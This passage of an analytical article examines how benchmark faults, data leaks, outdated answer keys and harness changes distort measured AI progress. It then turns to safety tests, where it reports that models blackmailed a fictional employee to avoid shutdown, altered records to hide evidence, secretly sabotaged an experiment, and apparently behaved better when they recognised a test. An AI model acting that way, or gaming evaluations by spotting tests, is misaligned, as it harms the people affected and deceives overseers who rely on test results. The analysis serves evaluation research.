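The figure of 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which probably include most of the faulty ones. The 82 faulty problems found make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Even if the 362 unaudited problems have no faults, that is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading model was already at 80.9%. Much of the slowdown could therefore come from the benchmark.

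Because the auditors looked only at problems that a model often failed, they were unlikely to find tests that let bad solutions pass. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review fixes by five models along with the original human fixes. The maintainers would have turned down many fixes that passed the tests, so a score of 80% doesn't mean a model can do 80% of a programmer's job on such issues. We can't tell from these refusals how many of the fixes were wrong, because a maintainer may refuse a fix that works but is badly written.

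### How faults and leaks change a measured gain

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and an older model can solve 60% by its own ability and a newer one 80%. The table shows what happens if every ordinary answer to 15 questions is marked wrong, if the newer model has memorised 20 questions with their solutions, or both.

| State of the benchmark | Older model | Newer model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
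| No faults, no leaks | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 15 faulty questions | 51 | 68 | 17 |
| 20 leaked questions | 60 | 84 | 24 |
| Both | 51 | 74 | 23 |

Faulty questions lower the better model's score more, because it would have solved more of them. They shrink every gain and limit the highest possible score. Leaked questions raise the score only of a model that was trained on them, so they usually favour the newer one. In the last row, 3 of the leaked questions are also faulty, and the newer model passes them because it has memorized what the tests require. The two problems partly cancel in its score, which is 6 points too low, but its lead over the older model is still 3 points too high.

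The table assumes that the older model has seen none of the benchmark material. This is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified, because the fixes were public before the benchmark existed, so GPT-4o could also have been trained on them. Contamination exaggerates progress only to the extent that newer models have seen or memorized more of the material than older ones.

### Signs that models had seen the problems

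OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One was a Django problem whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django introduced this parameter around version 4.1, and it included the parameter in its solution.

The auditors then had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced details they should not have had access to. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini wrote out parts of the issue and the exact fix. Opus quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the code. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and might have revealed them, a second judge model checked the most serious cases for hints.

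This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI did not estimate how much the exposure raised their scores. How much the exposure matters also depends on what the score is used for. A model's knowledge of Django's release notes may help a programmer who works on Django, but a bank whose code has never been public gets no such benefit, so a score that depends on remembered code will be too optimistic for it.

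OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real programming. That is reasonable for the last 6 points but would be hard to extend to the rise of more than 40 points since GPT-4o, because the best score on SWE-Bench Pro also rose, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement after finding fewer and milder leaks.

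The replacement also had faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of its 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a review by five engineers per task judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. If all the broken tasks had rejected every solution, no model could have scored above about 70%, so models must have passed some of them. Some had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and in 9.4% of all tasks this was the fault the engineers named most often. Because the benchmark had both faults that lower scores and faults that raise them, nobody could correct an old score by adding a fixed number of points.

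### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, had an even higher error rate. It originally contained 350 problems, including 50 in the hardest group, Tier 4. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, which leaves 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank much as before but all score higher.

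The jump could be very large. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article based on secondary leaderboards, gives GPT-5.5 about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the difference to the corrections. The problem counts cast some doubt on this. Epoch removed 7 Tier 4 problems and corrected 12. It keeps 2 public and scores models on the rest, 48 in the old version and 41 in the new. GPT-5.5's old score is equivalent to 17 out of 48. If it had failed all 7 removed problems and all 12 corrected ones, then solved all 12 after correction, its new score would be 29 out of 41, or 71%. Even this extreme case falls slightly short of 72.5%, so chance or different settings probably also contributed.

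The same arithmetic can make a comparison that mixes the two versions useful. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares the 88% that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored on the new Tier 4 with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, before the new version existed. A score below 10% means at most 4 problems out of 48. If every correction had favoured Opus 4.5, it would have scored 16 out of 41, or 39%. The exact size of the improvement is unknown, but the corrections can't account for most of it.

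Some old scores remain usable with more precision:

- Epoch has tested a selection of older models on the new version. Their new scores are directly comparable with those of newer models under the same settings.
- Someone with the old results for each problem can compare models on the 203 problems that Epoch left alone, 31 of them in Tier 4, again provided that the settings match.
- An old total belongs only beside other totals from the old version, and even there the date matters. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens to work with, because more and more of them were running out, and re-ran only some recent, strong models.
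- A company's own result may come from other problems. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a set of 180, for example, while Epoch used 290.

Epoch has also looked for leaks. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 237 of those 290 problems, which make up the three easier tiers. Epoch withholds the other 53 solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI could not see and 25% of the rest (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. But with only 53 withheld solutions in the easier tiers, the standard error of the difference there is between 7 and 8 points, so the check would often miss a leak that raised the score on the 237 problems by 10 points.

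An answer can also become easier to find without any leak. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by using a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The mathematician who wrote the problem had not known about the paper.

### Answer keys that go out of date

A correct answer key can become wrong when the world changes. SelfAware, a 2023 question set, gives China as the world's most populous country. The answer is now India, so a model that answers correctly loses a point.

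Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated answers in five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge. They picked out the questions whose answers can change over time, then used search engines and language models to find the current answers. As of July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the recorded answers to these questions were out of date, depending on the benchmark. The share of outdated answers across all questions is smaller, because most quiz questions ask about facts that do not change.

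An outdated answer key can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose the correct answers to 10 out of 100 questions have changed since the key was written. An older model scores 90, including 10 points for giving the old answers to those questions. A newer model answers 95 questions correctly by today's facts, including all 10 that changed, but scores only 85 because its answers to those 10 don't match the key.

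Jiang and colleagues measured how often eight models gave a current answer that the answer key marked wrong. Llama 2, from 2023, did so on 9% to 15% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, did so on 17% to 24%. The researchers suggest that newer models are affected more, but Llama 3.2 came out later than GPT-4o mini and had a rate of only 9% to 11%. How much factual information a model has learned may matter more than its release date, and they did not test any of the largest models.

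The highest figure, 64% for BoolQ, needs more caution than the others. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. Either the facts behind nearly two thirds of these questions have reversed, or the method counted some other mismatch as a change. In a manual check of 105 retrieved answers, about 90% accurately reflected the evidence found, so the other figures are likely to contain some errors too. Those figures, for the four other benchmarks, range from 24% to 37%, which is still enough to distort a comparison made up mainly of questions about current facts.

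Adding a date to a question keeps its answer from going out of date. For example, the most populous country in May 2023 will always be the same. Alternatively, the tester can update the key and rescore the saved answers. An older model will then lose points for facts that changed after its training, which is fair if the tester wants to know how useful the model is today, but unfair if they want to know how accurate it was on release.

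### A stable ranking and a valid level

Old questions can stay useful even when their source material changes. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied FreshStack, a benchmark for systems that search documents for passages that help to answer a question. They checked 203 questions about the LangChain framework against the documentation and code of ten related projects, as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's own share of this material shrank by two thirds over that year, but other projects had come to cover the same topics, and all but one of the questions remained fully answerable.

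Kuissi and colleagues then tested 14 retrieval systems on both versions and compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. How stable the ranking of the 14 systems looked depended on the measure. When the researchers measured the share of relevant documents that a system placed in its first 50 results, the correlation was 0.978, which means that only one of the 91 pairs of systems had changed places. On a measure that rewards varied and relevant documents among the first 10, it was 0.846, or 7 reversed pairs. When they measured how many of the facts needed for an answer appeared in the first 20 documents, it fell to 0.692, or 14 reversed pairs.

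Scores changed even though the rankings stayed similar. On the measure based on the first 10 documents, 12 of the 14 systems scored lower in 2025, including the strongest. Two systems would have met a minimum score of 0.50 in 2024 and none in 2025, although the same two were still the best. The correction to FrontierMath had a larger effect, making scores far higher while the rankings again stayed similar.

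A customer choosing between models that took the same version of a test needs only a ranking. The level of the scores matters for statements such as "models solve a third of the hardest problems", for rules that set a fixed limit, and for comparisons of a new model with an old recorded score.

FreshStack only weakly supports leaving a benchmark unchanged. It kept the same questions but used a judge model to decide again which of the 2025 documents were relevant. With the 2024 list, a system would have lost points for failing to find files that no longer existed. The study also covers a single topic, and none of its 14 systems was trained on leaked answers. A leak could change a ranking much more, since it helps some systems and not others.

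### When only the test software changes

Many benchmarks now test agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a file editor. The software that provides the tools and passes the results back to the model is part of the harness. According to Epoch AI, this software affects a model's score on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's ability does. Epoch has found that changing the agent software alone can shift scores by up to 15 points, compared with the 6-point rise that led OpenAI to examine the benchmark.

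Epoch's record has a break in February 2026, when it upgraded its agent software, the environments in which the code runs and the token limits. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after the upgrade. Epoch re-ran the most important models and now hides the older results by default.

A model can also get different scores on two harnesses, and both scores can be useful. Suppose a model scores 60% on a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 95% on a harness that its developer designed for it. The 60% is the right score to compare with an earlier model's score on the standard harness. The 95% is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable tools, but comparing it with an older model's score is fair only if that model also had suitable tools.

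Settings can affect scores on simple question-and-answer tests too. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and suspects that the settings differed, but companies often don't publish their prompts, so outsiders can't find the exact cause. Connection failures can also lower scores. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems ran into network errors or timeouts, which were usually marked as zero. Grok 4 scored 2%, but the errors could have hidden several correct answers.

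Other irregularities turn out to be harmless. Epoch uses only 484 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. Leaving them out could in theory change a score by up to 3.2 points, but when Epoch removed the same problems from another evaluator's results for GPT-5 mini, the score went from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Giving every model the same simple tools can reduce these effects. The official SWE-bench leaderboard has a section in which all models use the same minimal agent, with the agent's version number listed beside each result. This makes the models easier to compare but may underrate a model trained to use different tools.

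### Reuse, regrade or re-run

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks that they carry out through a computer's command line. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* proposes treating benchmarks like other software, with frequent corrections and a version number for every task. Under this proposal, testers reuse old results if a correction doesn't meaningfully affect scores. If only the checking program has changed, and it runs separately from the agent, they regrade the saved work. If the task itself or its environment has changed significantly, they run the old models again.

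Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and an older model passed five. Its makers then correct three tasks that affect scores and a spelling mistake in a fourth:

| Tasks | What changed | What happens to old results | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Nothing, or a spelling mistake | Reuse | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | The checking program had rejected good work | Regrade | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | A file in the environment gave the answer away | Re-run | 1 | 0 |
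| 10 | | | 5 | 6 |

A newer model passes eight tasks on the corrected version, so the fair comparison is eight against six, a gain of 20 points. Comparing its score with the old total of five would give a gain of 30. Rerunning only the tenth task also saves work, since testing 50 older models would take 50 new runs instead of 500. If the older model is no longer available, the testers can drop the tenth task and compare the other nine, of which the older model passed five.

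Epoch followed much the same procedure in January 2026, when it found faults in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. One had been graded incorrectly, so Epoch regraded the saved answers, and five models or settings gained a point. The other was worded incorrectly, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10%. The other models kept their old results, so each of their scores may be too low by at most one problem in 48.

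The rule depends on judging correctly which changes are too small to matter. In 1986, NAEP's organisers probably thought that moving familiar questions to another place in the booklet was a minor change, but it helped to produce a false collapse in reading scores. A sensible precaution is to re-run one or two old models on a sample of the tasks thought to have no important changes.

### Correcting a test or keeping it frozen

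Terminal-Bench argues that benchmarks need constant correction because faults are inevitable. A typical task in its third version has 20 files and about 4,000 lines of code, and new agents find loopholes and valid solutions that its makers did not foresee. But benchmark makers have little incentive to advertise their mistakes, and users dislike having many versions. Faults therefore remain until models have solved everything else, and then people abandon the whole benchmark, which is roughly what happened to SWE-bench Verified.

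Corrections can bias a benchmark if its makers look for faults only in questions that strong models fail. Fixing those questions raises scores, while models still get points for bad work on questions whose tests are too weak. The audit of SWE-bench Verified had this flaw. Checking a random sample of passes as well as failures would avoid this bias.

A frozen test with known faults can still reveal a decline. If a model passed many sound questions last year and its successor fails them under the same conditions, faults elsewhere in the set do not weaken that evidence. But the total score is a poor guide to how good the model is, and it becomes a poor guide to progress as models approach the test's ceiling.

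On balance, the case for correction is stronger, as long as the makers keep the old version with its results for each question and run some older models on the new one. Otherwise, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. For its safety tests, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* gives updated scores for some earlier models and advises against comparing its results with scores from anywhere else, because the rules, graders and questions change over time.

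Correcting a benchmark does not fix leaks, because a model that has memorised a solution will usually retain it after someone has repaired the tests. OpenAI recommends password protection for test files and canary strings, which are unique codes that let developers find the files in training data and remove them. It also favours questions that experts write in private. New questions take a great deal of expert time, and their scores can't be compared with old ones unless some models are tested on both sets.

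## Safety tests that newer models recognise or have been trained to pass

Most safety tests put a model in a tempting situation and record what it does. Unlike the problems in a programming benchmark, these situations have no solution that a model can memorise, so the questions and scoring can stay sound for years. But a newer model may recognise the situation as a test and behave better than it would in real use, or its developer may have trained it on similar situations. The failure rate can then fall much further than the model's behaviour has improved elsewhere.

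### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic published tests for agentic misalignment, its term for harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent. In the best-known scenario, the model handles email for a fictional company and learns from the messages that the company is about to shut it down and that the employee in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. The test records whether the model threatens to reveal the affair. Anthropic tested 16 models, and models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases, as the software developer Simon Willison reported. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

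Later Claude models did far better. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with that model in 2025, describes a larger set of scenarios, including some that let the model sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts on each model, half of them with reasoning on. Sonnet 4.5 never took a deceptive action with reasoning on, and did so twice with reasoning off. Kaplan had found that turning reasoning off revealed drift that reasoning had hidden. Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

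If the 26,000 prompts with reasoning on were independent, zero failures would put the true failure rate below about 1 in 9,000 with 95% confidence. But the prompts were probably far from independent. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of a similar set of tests, for reasons that Willison quotes. Those tests were many similar variants of three core scenarios, and the model's output often identified all three as tests. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind. The later claim of a perfect score may be open to the same doubt, even if it is accurate.

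### Training on similar situations

Anthropic had also trained its released models Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach a goal by unethical means, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the AI declined to use those means. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma.

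| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Failures on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI declines and reasons about ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

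The last two versions score almost the same on the test, but the one trained on advice did better in Anthropic's broader audits, in which another model puts the tested one through many simulated situations. Training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 and its successors.

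Some of the fall in blackmail was probably real, and not just the result of Sonnet 4.5 learning to pass the test. The model also improved on its predecessors in every category of harmful action that Anthropic measured in its broader audits, although other changes to its training may explain those gains.

Training on similar scenarios cannot explain the perfect scores of Opus 4.5 and later models, because Anthropic did not use it on them. These models could still be familiar with the test in weaker ways. For example, articles about the scenarios may have entered their training data, which is a form of contamination. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models that had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the scenarios. They also compared many sets of training data by how far each lowered the score on these scenarios. When a company keeps the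 data that gives the best score, part of the gain is likely to be luck or specific to the test.

The format of a test can matter as much as its subject. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. The model then misbehaved on six other tests, some of which measured sabotage. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A tester using only a frozen chat test would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

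Kutasov and colleagues explain the original blackmail results in a similar way. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. They suggest that in a scenario with tools, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. Adding tool descriptions to the training chats made a model improve faster on the blackmail test and its companion tests, even though the tools were useless in those chats. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so a small change to the test's wording can affect the failure rate.

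### Models that mention the test

Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 answered "I think you're testing me" in a test of whether it would flatter a user's political views. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". They often measure it by having a judge model look for such remarks in the answer or the reasoning, so the rate depends on what the judge counts. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) instructs its judge to count only clear evidence that the model understands it is being assessed, and not an ordinary offer to help with the task.

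This awareness can rise even when developers are training a model for something else. In an experimental training run at OpenAI, the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to 2025 research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), which reviews this work, describes a large increase after reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without any training against scheming. It also cites a study of OLMo-3, an open model whose intermediate versions are public. OLMo-3's remarks about tests were negligible throughout pre-training, became much more common after fine-tuning on example answers, declined after training on preferences between answers, and rose again after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. An old and a new model can therefore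 differ in awareness simply because they were trained differently.

A model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than Opus 4.5 did, but *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic as saying that further analysis suggested Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Kaplan notes that in 2026 an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the tests. A forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, names the evaluator as Apollo Research.

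Internal measurements can reveal that a model recognises a test even when its answer doesn't mention it. Anthropic examined Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. The prompt had the same format as a well-known experiment from December 2024. Opus 4.6 gave an ordinary answer, but the oracle's descriptions included Jones Foods, a fictional company from the experiment, and the month the experiment was published.

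A model can also be wrong when it suspects a test. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes wondered whether it was in a test because a database was empty or a theorem it had to prove was false. Testers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test during real work. Without that figure, a high rate of suspicion in a test may show only that the model is generally suspicious.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

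Heidari and colleagues review a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), which found that when open-weight reasoning models said they were being tested, this had little effect on how they behaved on benchmarks. Knecht and colleagues compared the models' unaided answers, and also supplied part of the reasoning themselves to see whether the answers changed. In contrast, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that awareness of being tested raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. Both results could be correct, since the studies used different models and tests.

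Knecht and colleagues studied models' remarks about tests, which leaves open whether recognition has an effect when a model doesn't mention it. In another study in the same review, Schoen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents about evaluation design, and the models then scored as safer without mentioning a test, which suggests that a similar effect is possible. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that several measures of evaluation awareness barely correlate in open models. A model's belief about the test's purpose may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to a belief that the test measures capabilities, and recommends reporting the different beliefs separately.

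Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 provides more direct evidence about the blackmail test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, researchers found that internal features connected with artificial situations became active when the model read the blackmail emails. When they suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Recognising tests therefore seems to have improved some of its results, but not to account for all of its progress over those models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested significantly more than earlier models, but with "only modest behavioral effects". Outsiders cannot easily check either result because they lack access to the models' internal activity.

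### New scenarios, new failures

Despite their perfect scores, the newer models still misbehaved in other simulations. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios and ran each one 20 times per model. In one, a founder closing his company asks the model to tidy the company's records, which include a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. In 8 of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 altered records in a way that could hide evidence. Opus 4.5 did so in 2 runs, Opus 4.8 in 1 and DeepSeek V4 in all 20.

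These figures can't be compared with Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate. The new scenarios involve different temptations, and Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, often adjusting the details to the models they were studying. They also didn't run Opus 4 on the new scenarios. The results are good evidence that a model with a perfect score on the old test can still behave harmfully in other ways, but they don't show whether such behaviour has become less common since 2025.

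The runs also did not show that models behave well whenever they suspect a test. In 11 of 20 runs of another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment that it objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Telling the explanations apart

The possible explanations for a lower failure rate predict different results on other tests:

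| Explanation for the fall on the old test | Matched new scenarios | Tests built from real use | Old test with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves better in general | Similar fall | Similar fall | Failures stay low |
| Its training covered situations like the test | Smaller fall | Smaller fall or none | Failures may stay low |
| It behaves better when it recognises a test | Similar fall if it recognises these too | Smaller fall or none | Failures rise |

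More than one explanation can be true of the same model, so real results may lie between these patterns.

Matched new scenarios use different stories and wording from the old ones but have the same kind of temptation, equally strong motives and equally clear evidence of wrongdoing. The tester can check the match by running the older model on both sets. If it fails equally often on each, the sets are about equally hard for that model. An even better method is to write all the scenarios together and randomly choose which to use now and which to keep secret, much as NAEP held back half of its early reading questions. The secret scenarios then differ from the others only by chance, and developers cannot train a model on them.

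A newer model may still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test. Testers can make this less likely by starting from real tasks and documents, with users' permission, and changing as little as possible. Nayan and colleagues recommend rewriting tests to resemble ordinary use, varying their templates and adding control prompts. But real work rarely gives a model an opportunity for blackmail, and Anthropic had never seen Claude do anything comparable outside a test when it released Sonnet 4.5. If the tester adds the opportunity, the task may look artificial again.

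A tester can try to suppress a model's recognition of a test by changing the model's internal activity. This avoids rewriting the test, but it does not always work. In an open model with 32 billion parameters, Nayan and colleagues could double or triple the number of remarks about tests this way, but could barely reduce that number. Such a change may also disturb unrelated behaviour, so the tester should compare it with an equally large change that has nothing to do with tests, and apply both to the older model as well.

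### A fall from 30% to 1%

Suppose an older model fails 30% of the 200 scenarios in a frozen safety test, and its successor fails 1%. A tester then writes 200 new scenarios matched to the originals and runs both models on them. The older model again fails 30%, but the successor fails 18%.

| Result | What it supports | On what assumption |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 1% on the old test | The successor rarely fails in these scenarios | The judge, harness and settings were the same |
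| From 30% to 18% on the new scenarios | The successor fails less often in situations of this kind, by about 12 points | The new scenarios represent such situations, and the successor does not behave better just because it recognises a test |
| A fall 17 points larger on the old test | Much of the old test's gain is specific to that test | Apart from familiarity, the two sets are equally hard for both models |

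The last figure is the difference between the two falls:

$$(30 - 1) - (30 - 18) = 17$$

Only 12 of the 29 points carried over to new scenarios, and the tester can't determine from this result why the rest did not. The developer may have trained the successor on similar situations, or the successor may have recognised the old test from published descriptions.

Evaluators need the older model's result on the new scenarios to measure how much the successor has changed. If the older model had failed 15% of them, the successor's 18% would suggest a slight decline. If it had failed 45%, the successor would have improved by 27 points, almost as much as on the old test. When the older model is no longer available, evaluators can use the 18% to describe the successor's present behaviour, but not to measure the change.

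With 200 independent scenarios in each set, the 95% interval for the 12-point improvement runs from about 4 to 20 points, and the interval for the 17-point difference runs from about 6 to 28. With only 20 scenarios in each set, the improvement would be 12 points plus or minus 26, so the tester couldn't distinguish it from no change. The same problem arises if the tester writes 200 versions of a few basic stories.

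Even the 12 points may overstate the improvement if the successor recognises tests more often. Suppose it suspects a test in half of the new scenarios and fails 6% of those, but fails 30% of the others. Its average failure rate is 18%, but when it doesn't suspect a test, it fails as often as the older model. Recognition may have produced the whole improvement, or the scenarios that look most like tests may be the easiest to behave well in. If the tester suppresses recognition and the successor's overall failure rate rises to 30% while the older model's stays the same, it becomes much more likely that recognition produced the improvement. If the successor's rate stays at 18% although the suppression clearly worked, recognition probably did not cause the improvement.

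## Company safety rules that name a past year as the baseline

Several AI companies have written rules for deciding whether to release a model, since even a well-designed safety test doesn't settle that question. The rules list dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. Some use a past year as the baseline instead of a specific old model or recorded score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model's help to would-be attackers with the tools available in 2021, and its effect on AI research with the work done in 2024.

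### The tools of 2021

OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model that reaches High must have strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must have them during development too.

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the baseline is roughly search engines, textbooks and scientific papers, without chatbots.

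OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity has no baseline year. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. Under a literal reading, an equally capable successor might not qualify, because the first model would already have removed those bottlenecks. OpenAI almost certainly didn't intend this, and a baseline year would have ruled out that reading.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It keeps the 2021 baseline for the middle of its three tiers of biological and chemical risk. The lowest tier includes models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, but OpenAI names no year for this comparison. One model could therefore fit both tiers. If search engines now answer questions with AI, a new chatbot may offer little advantage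 over them but a large advantage over the tools of 2021. The middle tier has to take priority, or the 2021 baseline would have no effect.

### Rebuilding 2021 for a control group

To apply a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. The company's leadership makes the final decision. The procedure does not require a comparison with people who have only 2021 tools, so the baseline may enter the decision only through the experts' judgement of what such people could do.

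The direct way to measure the difference is a randomised trial of novices working with and without AI. One such trial, published in 2026, had 153 participants in a biology laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the groups were nearly equal in size, these percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76.

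With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI than with the internet alone, and an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −9 to +6 points. At the upper end, AI would nearly double the completion rate. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the true completion rate with AI were about 22%, more than three times the rate with the internet alone. The full sequence was so hard that almost everyone failed, which makes differences between groups hard to detect. Success rates on the individual steps would be more informative.

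The trial gives no evidence that AI helped, but it cannot rule out a worrying amount of help. That matters because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule out that they had. A laboratory study also takes months to run and publish, so its results apply to older models than the one a company is about to release.

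The internet-only group is not a 2021 control group either. Several things have changed since then, and they bias the comparison in different directions:

- If search engines show AI-written answers, or participants open a chatbot on their own phones, the control group gets some of the help that the trial is meant to measure. The measured benefit of AI will then be too small.
- Researchers have published papers, instructions and videos since 2021, and laboratory products may have become easier to use. These improve the control group's results even if nobody in it uses AI, so the trial will again understate the gain over 2021.
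- Novices who have relied on chatbots for years may be worse at searching for information than novices were in 2021. That would lower the control group's results and make the gain look too large.

Testers can reduce the first problem by supplying the computers, blocking AI services and AI search answers, and checking which pages people visited. They could address the second by limiting the control group to a library of material from before 2022. They have no comparable remedy for the third. A historical control would avoid it, but only if somebody had given novices the same tasks in 2021 under similar conditions.

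A current risk decision may not require an exact reconstruction of the 2021 baseline. If a model enables many novices to do something that hardly any novices today can do with an ordinary internet connection, small changes in the web since 2021 will not explain the gap. The details of the baseline matter more when the measured benefit is small, as it was in this trial.

### The pace of 2024

The self-improvement thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect, relative to a 2024 baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Unlike the 2021 baseline, the 2024 baseline includes access to chatbots, since OpenAI's staff already had the company's own models that year.

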